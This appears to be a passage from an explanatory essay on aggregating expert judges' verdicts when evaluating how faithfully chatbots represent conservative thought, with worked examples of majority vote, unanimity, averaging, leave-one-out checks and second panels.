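They recommend the median (the middle verdict) or the mode (the most common one). In their simulations, adding more experts made the average less erratic but did not remove its bias. Switching from the average to the median or mode changed the order of at least some parties in 20% to 50% of countries, depending on the year and scale. They also repeated an earlier study of how voters learn about parties' changes of position. The main effect shrank to 57% of its original size with the median and 41% with the mode, and was no longer statistically significant.

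The median suits a question with one right answer that most experts can find. For the simulations, the researchers treated the majority's view of the scale as the truth. An evaluator can't assume that the view of a tradition's largest faction is the truth. If five judges give an answer 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, the median of 5 doesn't show that two judges rejected it, and the mean of 3.4 is a score that no judge gave.

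The effect is easier to see with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose three conservative factions, A, B and C, judge the same 20 answers. A accepts 16 as faithful to conservatism, B accepts 14 and C accepts 6. A accepts every answer that B accepts, and B accepts every answer that C accepts.

| Answers | Faction A | Faction B | Faction C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 7 to 14 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
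| 15 and 16 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 17 to 20 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

An evaluator with three seats could fill them in several ways. Assume for now that judges from the same faction always agree.

| Panel | Majority vote | Unanimity | Any one judge | Average of judges' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each from A, B and C | 70% | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| Two from A, one from C | 80% | 30% | 80% | 63% |
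| Two from C, one from A | 30% | 30% | 80% | 47% |

Under majority vote, two panels made up entirely of conservatives can give the model scores of 30% and 80%, even if no judge changes a verdict. A recruiter who filled two seats from one faction would determine the result in advance.

Requiring unanimity removes this problem, since all three panels then give 30%, but it lets the strictest faction set the score, however few seats or followers it has. Accepting any answer that at least one judge accepts lets the most lenient faction set the score instead. The average changes less than the majority vote when the seats change, but it doesn't show how far the judges disagree.

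The rule can also decide which of two chatbots wins. Suppose the chatbot above competes with another for which A accepts 15 answers, B 13 and C 11, and that B again accepts every answer C accepts, and A every answer B accepts. With one judge from each faction, the first chatbot wins by 70% to 65% under majority vote, but the second wins by 55% to 30% under unanimity and by 65% to 60% on the average. The results differ because A and B slightly prefer the first chatbot, while C strongly prefers the second.

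The right rule depends on the evaluator's purpose. Majority vote suits an evaluator who wants to know what most of the seated factions would accept, and unanimity suits one who needs answers that nobody in the tradition will disown. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing any verdicts, since otherwise they could pick the one that produces the result they prefer.

### Checking whether the result is stable

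The simplest check is to publish each faction's score. In the 20-answer test, the scores are 80%, 70% and 30%, so someone who thinks the evaluator gave C too many seats can work out the result with fewer.

The evaluator should then leave out one faction at a time. With two factions left, a majority vote can tie, so it is clearer to count the answers that both accept and those that only one accepts.

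| Faction left out | Accepted by both others | Accepted by only one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| B | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| C | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Most of the disagreement disappears without C, so the evaluator should now read C's reasons for rejecting answers 7 to 14. This doesn't show that C is wrong or that the evaluator should remove C.

Agreement figures alone could mislead. Alpha is 0.74 between A and B, 0.22 between B and C, and 0.02 between A and C. The last figure is barely better than chance, yet A accepts every answer that C accepts and differs only in accepting more. The evaluator should publish a table of the factions' verdicts beside alpha to show this pattern.

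With only one judge from each faction, an evaluator can't tell whether faction C is strict or its judge happens to be. Three judges from each faction would help to tell which. If C's three judges agree with one another on about 18 of the 20 answers and with A's judges on about 10, the factions probably do disagree. If C's judges agree with one another on only 11, the evaluator has learned little about C. The rubric may be unclear, or the recruiter may have mistaken two factions for one.

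Nine judges also allow the evaluator to see what smaller panels would have decided. There are 84 ways to choose three judges from nine. If the judges in each faction always agree, majority vote gives these results:

- 80% for 19 of the possible panels
- 70% for 46
- 30% for 19

A recruiter who picked three of the nine at random would therefore have a 23% chance of reporting that the chatbot is faithful only 30% of the time. Real judges from the same faction won't always agree, but a computer can run the same calculation on their actual verdicts in seconds. If nearly all the possible panels give similar scores, it hardly matters which three of the nine are chosen.

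That calculation can't include people the recruiter never found. To check whether such people would change the result, the evaluator needs a second panel recruited another way. The Chapel Hill researchers had a similar check when they compared their results with separate surveys. If the first panel came from nominations that began at think tanks, the second could come from an open call or from conservatives who answered a survey. Someone else should recruit it, without using any judges from the first panel. The new judges should mark the same answers under the same rubric, without seeing the earlier verdicts.

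The evaluator must compare the two panels answer by answer, because matching totals can hide a lot of disagreement. Two panels could each accept 14 of 20 answers, with only eight accepted by both. Both would report 70% despite disagreeing about 12 answers. The evaluator should also compare the same faction across the two panels. If free-marketeers accept 80% of the answers on the first panel and 50% on the second, the label "free-market conservative" does not predict a judge's verdict very well.

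A second panel can mark just a random sample of the answers. If it marks 100 and disagrees with the first panel on 15, the evaluator can estimate that the panels would disagree on about 9% to 23% of the full set. That range is precise enough to decide whether to add a small caution to the original result or convene a new panel. But if both panels consist of professors, their agreement may only show what professors think, so at least one panel should include adherents of the tradition from outside universities.

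### When to report a disagreement

Some disagreements come from mistakes, such as when a judge misses a sentence, misreads the rubric or believes a false claim about Engels. Judges can resolve these by explaining their reasons to each other and marking the answer again, but the evaluator should keep the original verdicts so that readers can see how many changed. If a few disagreements remain, with no pattern by faction or topic, a majority vote is a reasonable way to settle them.

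The evaluator should report a disagreement when the factions divide consistently and give reasons based on different principles. Suppose an answer supports child payments. All three free-market judges reject it because the payments expand the state, and all three family-minded judges accept it because the payments help a parent stay at home. Neither side has misread the answer. Adding two more free-market judges would produce a majority for rejecting it, but readers would learn nothing new about conservatism. The evaluator should label the answer "disputed" and note who accepts it and why.

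This matters even more when the verdicts become gold labels, because an automated judge trained on majority votes will fail every answer that uses the minority's argument. The judge should instead be trained to identify disputed answers as disputed, or to give a separate score for each faction.

A faction could abuse this practice by rejecting nearly every answer, which would make those answers disputed. The shared invented answers help detect this. If C rejects an answer that repeats principles from C's own published statements, its judges may be marking carelessly or trying to lower the score. If C accepts such answers and gives clear reasons for rejecting the others, the low score is a real finding.

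Companies and journalists will still want one number. The evaluator can give them one if the same sentence gives the voting rule and each faction's score: "70% by majority vote of three factions, which separately accepted 80%, 70% and 30%." If leaving out a faction or using the second panel would change which chatbot wins, the evaluator should call the comparison unresolved.
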